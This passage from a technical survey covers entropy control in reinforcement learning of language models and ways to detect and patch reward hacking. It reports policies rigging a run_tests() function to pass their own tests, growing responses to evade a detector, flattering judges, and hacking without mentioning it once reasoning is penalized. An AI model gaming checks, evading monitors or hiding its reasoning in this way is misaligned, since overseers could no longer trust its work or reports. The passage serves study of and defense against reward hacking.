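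STEER, from Hao and colleagues, covers all four cases in the table above. It estimates how much each token's update would change entropy and shrinks the update in proportion, down to 0.7 of its normal size for the token with the largest effect in the batch. It restrains increases in entropy as well as decreases, on the grounds that a sudden increase can also do harm.

An adaptive bonus keeps the ordinary entropy term but adjusts its coefficient $\alpha$ during training. Skywork's developers applied the bonus only while entropy was below a threshold $\delta$. A stored coefficient grows by a fixed amount at each step below the threshold and shrinks by the same amount at each step above it. The trainer has to choose $\delta$ instead of $\alpha$. Jin and colleagues set $\delta$ to the model's initial entropy. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising while entropy hovered around that level, so a policy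 can improve without its outputs becoming less varied.

### Bonuses on selected tokens

Another approach, from Shen, excludes implausible tokens from the entropy bonus so that the model isn't rewarded for spreading probability over them. It calculates entropy over the remaining tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, and adjusts the bonus's coefficient automatically. Shen reports consistent gains over the baselines on mathematics benchmarks.

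Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Regularizing Activation*, measure entropy only on the 20% of tokens in each response where it is highest. They warn that forcing entropy up everywhere would insert unintended tokens where the next token should be nearly certain, and could corrupt the whole response.

One method changes the update but not the sampling. When measured entropy is too low, the trainer calculates the update for successful responses as if the policy were more certain than it is. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, which the trainer sharpens to 94% and 6% for this calculation. The push toward a sampled token is proportional to one minus its probability, so it falls from 0.20 to 0.06 for the common token and rises from 0.80 to 0.94 for the rare one. The update therefore reinforces unusual choices in successful responses more strongly, and entropy recovers.

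Kang and colleagues report improvements over GRPO of 9.0% on AIME 2024 and 37.4% on AIME 2025 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are presumably relative gains. GRPO runs reported elsewhere for this model score about 14% on AIME 2025, so a 37.4% relative gain would be about five percentage points, or one or two of the 30 problems.

Giving high-entropy tokens a larger advantage sounds similar, but it makes entropy fall faster once a decline has begun, because those tokens change entropy the most in both directions. Hao and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both observed this.

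### Results side by side

Jin et al. and Hao et al. both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 17,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Their benchmark sets differ slightly, so figures in the last column can be compared only with each other. "Any of 64" is the share of mathematics problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers was correct.

| Training | Entropy | Mathematics | Any of 64 | Coding | Mathematics (Hao and colleagues) |
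|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% | 44.2% |
| GRPO, one update per batch instead of four | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 7.9% | – |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% | 44.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% | 45.7% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% | 44.4% |
| Random positive tokens dropped | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 8.8% | – |
| Adaptive bonus, $\delta=0.366$ | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% | – |
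| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% | – |
| Larger advantage for high-entropy tokens | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 11.8% | 45.1% |
| STEER | – | – | – | – | 48.6% |

Entropy varied by a factor of about 30 across Jin and colleagues' runs, while mathematics accuracy stayed within about two points. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-best average. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports the same mismatch between entropy and accuracy with other methods. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with one of them still scored 71.0% on MATH-500, even though its entropy fell close to zero early in training.

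Higher entropy did help the policy find a correct answer at least once. Every run in the table that kept entropy well above GRPO's level scored roughly two to four and a half points higher on that measure. This is the clearest benefit in these results, and it matters for systems that sample many answers and check them.

By contrast, the two runs with the lowest entropy had the highest coding accuracy. Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.89 between entropy and coding accuracy during training. None of the training data was code, so a trainer who keeps entropy high should test the model on tasks outside the training data.

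STEER's gain of 4.4 points over GRPO, averaged over two training runs, is the largest here. STEER also beat GRPO by 0.5 to 2.5 points in Hao and colleagues' coding experiments, where the models did train on code. Part of the 4.4-point gain may not require controlling entropy, since OPO, which changes the baseline and has no entropy mechanism, scored 46.4% in the same comparison, higher than every entropy method except STEER.

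The simplest options keep the existing formula and change only the training settings or data. Making one update per batch of rollouts instead of four left entropy more than six times as high but lowered accuracy by about a point. More varied training problems also generally slow the fall in entropy. In STILL-3, sampling rollouts at a temperature of 1.2, which flattens the token probabilities, gave lower rewards at first but better final accuracy on AIME 2024 than temperatures of 0.6 or 1.0. Chen and colleagues caution that higher temperatures can produce repetition and gibberish.

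### Entropy terms and learned rewards

These results all concern exploration under verifiable rewards. There is almost no evidence that an entropy term reduces hacking of a learned reward.

In theory, an entropy bonus is a poor defense because it never changes which response is most probable at the optimum. Among the three egg answers from the first section, the padded one has the highest learned score. The table shows its probability under the optimal policy with an entropy bonus over those three answers, and then with a KL penalty and the earlier reference model, which pads 2% of the time.

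| Coefficient | Padded, entropy bonus | Padded, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 85% |

Even an enormous entropy bonus would leave the padded answer with a probability of one third. The KL penalty does better because, unlike an entropy bonus, it pulls the policy toward the reference model, which seldom pads.

An entropy bonus can also reward length. The entropy of a whole response is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, so if a trainer adds $\alpha$ times that sum to the reward, each extra token at which the policy is uncertain increases the reward. If the policy's entropy averages 0.3 per token, 100 more tokens add $30\alpha$. Averaging the entropy over tokens instead of summing it removes this incentive.

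The most direct test is *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which replaced the KL penalty in the reward with an entropy bonus. It trained Pythia models of 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters at several coefficients and learning rates to study over-optimization. As the title indicates, it presents the results as failures.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) is more hopeful about entropy. It argues that methods based on staying close to the initial policy remain open to reward hacking, and proposes a weighted entropy for training on preference data:

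$$H_w(\pi)=-\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The weights $w(y)$ can be small for undesirable responses, so that spreading probability over them adds little to the bonus. This addresses the incentive to produce nonsense, but it requires weights that do not share the reward's errors.

The remaining evidence is weak. *Information Dense Question Answering for RLHF*, a Stanford student project by Bhateja, added what it calls an entropy bonus to PPO with a reward model trained on WebGPT comparisons. With Llama-7B, average length fell from 380 to 199, and repeated three-word sequences fell by about a third. A score for similarity to human answers also fell, from 0.287 to 0.175. With Pythia-1B, length hardly changed.

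A missing minus sign, rather than entropy, may explain the shorter answers. The project's printed formula sums $p\log p$ over the sampled tokens, without the minus sign that entropy requires. If the code matches the formula, each token added between −0.37 and 0 to the reward, so the term in effect penalized length.

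## Checking whether a patch removed the exploit or moved it

Bhateja's Llama policy wrote shorter and less repetitive answers, but the answers also became less similar to human ones. A countermeasure can remove the symptom it targets without making the answers better. It may also only move the exploit, if the policy finds another easy way to earn the same reward.

### A test with three conditions

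A patch has succeeded if all of the following hold:

- The learned reward rises during training, not counting any bonus or penalty that the trainer added.
- An outside measure of quality, which training did not use, rises in a length-matched comparison.
- No other cheap feature has become much more common.

The first condition catches a patch so strict that the policy learns nothing, as happened with Singhal and colleagues' length penalty on two of three datasets. The second catches a policy that scores well only on its own reward model, and the third catches an exploit that has moved. With a verifiable reward, the first condition applies to the score on the check, and the outside measure can be a second check that the policy can't influence, such as hidden tests.

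A successful patch often produces better answers but a lower final learned reward than training without the patch, because part of the unpatched gain in reward came from the exploit.

Exploits tend to move because a reward model usually has several biases. In their survey, Wang and colleagues group padding, flattery, excessive politeness and formatting tricks together as surface features, and argue that policies learn them because they are easier than better reasoning. Removing the largest bias can even strengthen the others under GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose half the answers in a group contain a list, which adds 0.6 to the score and so produces a standard deviation of 0.3. Length and quality independently produce standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.2. The total standard deviation is then 0.97, and a list raises an answer's advantage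 by 0.62. Without the length bias, the total falls to 0.36, and a list raises the advantage by 1.66. The push toward quality grows by the same factor, but lists still have more influence than quality.

### Formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured formatting biases in preference models using pairs of answers that differed in only one format. For example, they removed the bolding from answers that contained it and recorded how often a model preferred the original. They used 200 pairs per format. An unbiased model should prefer the original about 50% of the time.

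Their tests included OffsetBias, a reward model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning an existing model, FsfairX, to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias.

| Format | FsfairX prefers it | OffsetBias prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38.0% |
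| Emojis | 15.0% | 28.0% |

The bias toward lists grew, and a mild bias toward an affirmative tone became a stronger bias against it. A trainer who checked only the targeted biases would have missed both changes.

New training data can easily cause this kind of side effect. When Zhang and colleagues made 0.7% of the data pairs in which the preferred answer had a list, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favoring bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Anyone who adds corrective examples to a reward model's data should check whether the preferred answers in those examples share some incidental format.

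Training that kept sampling new answers from the current policy amplified these biases more. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO increased the use of bold and lists more than a single round of DPO did, so a best-of-N test or one round of DPO may understate how far an exploit will spread.

Their own remedy adapts ODIN's two heads, replacing length with a count of bold words or list items. Because most answers contain no bold text, the correlation between reward and this count is unstable in many batches. They solved this by grouping the pairs that contain the format and skipping the extra loss for the rest. The preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with no loss of accuracy on difficult chat prompts. Deleting every pair that contained either format reduced the biases about as much, but it discarded 57% of the data and cut accuracy on those prompts from 71.4%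 to 64.4%. They used the repaired model to rank existing chatbots and did not report training a policy against it, so it is unknown whether a policy would have started exploiting another format.

### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method for features that a program can't simply delete. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add a feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people compared the two versions for each of 100 questions.

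The human comparisons matter because a feature is an exploit only to the extent that the reward model favors it more than people do. On average, four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% for the reward models and 20.9% for people. The reward models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, but people preferred them at about the same rate.

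To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The interval is for the last column.

| Feature | Reward model prefers it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
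| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The fix reduced every preference, but agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. Agreement may have fallen slightly for flattery and structure. The reward models originally had no excess preference for either, so the fix overcorrected. Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed in any of these cases, so it could not have shown where the fix helped and where it may have hurt.

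The study also shows a danger in using a language model as the outside measure. Three prompted judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. A policy that learns to flatter may therefore score higher with such a judge without having improved.

### What to track

A trainer can compute the following on a few hundred answers to fixed, held-out prompts, before training and at every saved checkpoint.

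| Feature | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Formatting | Share of answers with lists, bold text, emojis or links |
| Flattery | Share that praise the user or agree with a false premise |
| Stock openings | Share that begin with the most common first few words |
| Vagueness and jargon | Share in which a judge finds no specific claim, or needless technical terms |
| Repeated themes | Words whose share of answers to unrelated prompts has grown most |
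| Unfinished answers | Share that reach the token limit or never give a final answer |
| Length | The full distribution, since an average can hide lengths gathering at a bonus threshold |

The measure of repeated themes compares answers to different prompts and does not need a list of suspect words. The other measures in the table work only for features that someone has already named.

### Penalties written during training

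Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate the search for new exploits. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a learned reward as the main signal and subtracts penalties that another language model writes as training proceeds:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-0.5\,n(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $n$ is the number of active penalties that a judge finds the response triggered. Each penalized behavior therefore lowers the reward by half a point.

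Every five steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 rollouts from the previous step, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for flaws in the responses that scored above their group's average and describes each flaw as a rule that a judge can check on a single response. A flaw counts only if it appears under at least two prompts. A second pass rejects any rule that an active penalty already covers, and each search adds at most one penalty. A smaller, faster model checks every rollout against the active penalties, and a penalty lapses when none of the rollouts sampled at a step triggers it. The search runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

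Baldo and colleagues tried this on two tasks, training a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps of 512 rollouts. In the first task, the policy wrote a counselor's next reply to a patient, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored the reply. The outside measure was MindEval, in which one model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. In the second task, the policy wrote short stories, which a reward model trained on readers' preferences scored. The outside measure was a creative writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

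| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | Step 200 | Learned score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the penalties lowered the learned score and improved the benchmark results. Baldo and colleagues say that Dynalize stops the decline in quality, but both benchmark scores still ended below their peaks. Some of that drop may be noise, since the highest score among many checkpoints is partly due to luck.

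Without penalties, a few habits became widespread. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, "Okay" spread at the same rate until a penalty that named it took effect. The habits also reached the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In the story task, the share of reasoning that named the internet forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

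One patient in the published examples says that irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone opens with "Okay", recaps the patient's week, offers three techniques in a bulleted list and asks which would work. The policy trained with penalties asks what happened as the irritation built up, but it opens with "Got it", another stock phrase. One example can't establish a pattern, but a trainer should count substitutions like this, where one stock opening replaces another.

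Dynalize penalized 20 behaviors in counseling replies. Without the penalties, more than 90% of the policy's replies showed at least one of these behaviors, and the average was over four per reply. With the penalties, the average was below two. This comparison favors Dynalize because its policy had trained against the same rules and the same judge. MindEval's rating of natural, unformulaic communication is more convincing because it did not depend on the list. Near the end of training, the policy scored 2.52 on that scale without penalties and 3.66 with them.

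The evidence falls short of the test above in two ways. First, no people rated the final policies. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patient and rated the conversations, although the gaps were at least as large when two other models were the judges. Second, the comparison was not matched for length. The policy without penalties wrote longer replies, and MindEval's instructions to the judge included guidelines on length, so part of the gap in counseling may reflect length alone.

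Dynalize also finds an exploit only after it has begun to spread. If a behavior appears independently in a share $q$ of rollouts, the chance that a sample shows it under at least two of the 16 prompts is

$$1-(1-q)^{32}-16\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)(1-q)^{30}$$

This chance is 4% when $q$ is 1%, 47% when it is 5%, and 84% when it is 10%. The true chance is lower, because the searching model also has to recognize the behavior as a flaw.

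Another weakness is that the penalties overlap. Even after the second pass, five of the 20 counseling rules concern unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques. If three of them were active together, one such explanation could lower the score by 1.5 points, which might teach a counselor to leave out explanations that some patients need.

### Retraining the reward model on known exploits

Dynalize produces a list of exploits with examples of each, which a trainer could instead use to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from the counseling rollouts. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalty and scored high under the original reward model, while the rejected response triggered at least one penalty. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and trained a new reward model.

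The new reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.6%, about the same as the old one's 78.5%. When a policy was trained against it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the learned score kept rising. Retraining therefore did not prevent over-optimization, and held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits found with the new reward model as mostly different. Some clearly are. For example, one new penalty targets replies of a single word or fragment, such as "Night.", the opposite of the padding that many of the original penalties addressed. But several of the 15 new rules closely match old ones, including those on asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words and explaining the clinical rationale. Retraining seems to have replaced some exploits with new ones and left others in place. The paper does not report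 how common each old behavior was before and after retraining, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

The researchers also let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and averaged the reward model's scores. The reward model's input then included earlier replies, so it might have penalized repetition. Without penalties, quality still peaked and then declined, and some of the same exploits appeared.

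### Side effects of a length penalty

A length penalty can also change how a policy works on tasks outside its training data. Researchers examined this in 2026 by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, using a verifiable reward plus Arora and Zanette's penalty on long correct answers. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held steady, so an audit limited to mathematics would have found nothing wrong.

They then gave the policy a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, the model recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with a penalty weight of 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the wrong answers, the policy had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors. When told to think step by step, it went back to reciting the text word by word. The drop in accuracy is a little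 over twice its standard error, with 100 samples for each model. Some of the drop may come from reinforcement learning itself rather than the penalty, because the comparison was with the model before any reinforcement learning.

A more heavily penalized policy took another shortcut. When asked to move one method out of a class and return the whole class, it often stopped before copying the remaining methods, which needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered fully. A model that read the policy's reasoning could not predict the omissions.

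Other changes were small. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, blunt refusals became more common and explained refusals less common, but the overall refusal rate changed only slightly. On 100 ordinary chat prompts, a judge found no clear change in confident errors, confusion, tone or the amount of information.

### Two measures of faithfulness

Shorter reasoning might also omit the real basis for an answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option C. When the hint makes the model switch to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning is faithful, meaning that it acknowledges the hint.

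Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor" and concluded that their length penalty made reasoning less faithful. The 2026 experiment used a model to judge whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. By this measure, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty, including on Arora and Zanette's own models.

The results conflict because the two methods count different things. A response might mention the professor's opinion, include a statement that the policy must reason independently, and then give the professor's answer. Keyword search counts this response as faithful because it mentions the hint, but the judge does not because it denies relying on the hint. Suppose that out of every 100 switched answers, the number that mention the hint falls from 60 to 45 after training, while the number that admit relying on it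 rises from 20 to 30. Faithfulness would then fall as measured by keyword search but rise as measured by the judge.

The second measure is closer to what a reader of the reasoning needs to know, but it also depends on the setup. Moving the hint elsewhere in the prompt changed the measured rates considerably. Shorter reasoning explains only part of the rise. At the strongest penalty, about 59% of the rise remained after the researchers accounted for length, and they found no convincing explanation for that remainder. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

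### Penalizing or discarding flagged answers

A trainer who can detect an exploit can use the detector in two simple ways. A penalty lowers the reward of flagged rollouts, while screening removes them from the update. *Steering RL Training* compares the two on coding problems with a verifiable reward.

The reward had a deliberate loophole. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, and the policy could replace that function by writing its own version. Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited this or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After 200 steps of GRPO, it passed only its own tests in about 79% of answers, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the function.

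With a perfect detector, cheating was about 0% with a penalty and 0.9% with screening, and both policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Some cheating remained with screening because it removed only wrong answers with rigged tests. Correct answers that also replaced the function stayed in the update, so the policy learned to replace it more and more often.

With imperfect detectors, penalties prevented cheating more reliably than screening. Cheating exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. But penalties also harmed coding ability more, leaving the policy 2.3 percentage points worse than screening did at equal detector accuracy. Each setting had only three runs, and results varied widely between them.

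The penalty run that failed shows how to set the size of a penalty. Passing the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting 0.5, and the penalty was 3. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, a cheating answer averaged 0.8 points, while most honest wrong answers got 0.5. Suppose more generally that the detector flags cheating answers with probability $q$ and honest ones with probability $u$, and that passing earns $C$. Cheating pays less than an honest failure only if the penalty $P$ satisfies

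$$P>\frac{C}{q-u}$$

With $C=3$, this requires a penalty above 3.75 if the detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, and above 7.5 if it is right 70% of the time. False alarms add noise to the rewards of honest answers, with a standard deviation of $P\sqrt{u(1-u)}$, which is 1.1 points at the first threshold and 3.4 at the second. A standard deviation of 3.4 is larger than the reward for a correct solution, which helps explain why weak detectors harm learning.

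The formula treats the detector's mistakes as random, but some mistakes may help discourage cheating. A language model judge was right only about half the time during training, though it flagged 85% to 95% of cheating answers, and using it as a penalty still gave some protection. In earlier tests, it had been better at recognizing any attempt to replace the function than at recognizing successful cheating. Many of its false alarms may therefore have been failed attempts, and penalizing them may have discouraged the model from trying to replace the function.

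A policy can also learn to evade the detector. In one run with the judge and screening, responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, far longer than in other runs, and the judge was much less accurate on long responses. The policy eventually cheated in nearly all the answers that passed the screen. A sudden growth in length can therefore indicate a different exploit, even when the reward does not favor length.

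Pressure on a policy's reasoning can hide an exploit in a similar way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. During that run, the model openly mentioned reward hacking less often and hacked without mentioning it more often.

### An audit of an invented run

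Suppose a trainer fine-tunes an assistant with a learned reward, finds that its answers have nearly doubled in length, and trains it again with a length penalty. The trainer then compares both policies with the original model on 500 held-out prompts. People also compare each policy with the original on 300 pairs of answers of about equal length.

| Measure | Before training | Reward model alone | With length penalty |
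|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score, without the penalty | 0.00 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Average tokens | 210 | 390 | 220 |
| Win rate, model judge | – | 66% | 63% |
| Win rate, people, equal length | – | 52% | 51% |
| Answers with a list | 18% | 35% | 61% |
| Answers that open with praise | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| Vague answers | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| Unfinished answers | 1% | 4% | 1% |

The run meets the first condition, since the penalty controlled length and the learned score still rose, but it does not meet the second. The human win rate was 51% over 300 comparisons, with a standard error of about 3 points, so people found no measurable improvement. The model judge's 63% win rate does not change this, because the judge may be as biased toward lists and praise as the reward model is.

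The run also fails the third condition. Lists and praise are far more common than before, and more common than in the run without the penalty. The change in vague answers is small enough to be due to chance.

To find out how much these features contribute to the score, the trainer edits 200 answers of each kind. Turning lists into plain sentences lowers the learned score by 0.8 on average, and deleting the opening praise lowers it by 0.5. Multiplying each effect by the change in how often the feature appears gives

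$$0.43\times0.8+0.32\times0.5\approx0.50$$

Lists and praise account for about 46% of the 1.10-point rise, compared with 12% of the rise in the first run. People who compare the edited pairs prefer the version with a list 54% of the time, which is within the margin of error of an even split, and the version with praise 38% of the time. The reward model therefore overvalues both features.

The penalty removed the padding but moved the exploit to lists and praise. The trainer should keep the length penalty, correct the reward model's preference for both features, and repeat the whole audit on several new runs. The other 0.60 points of the rise are still unexplained, so someone should also check the highest-scoring answers for a feature missing from the table.
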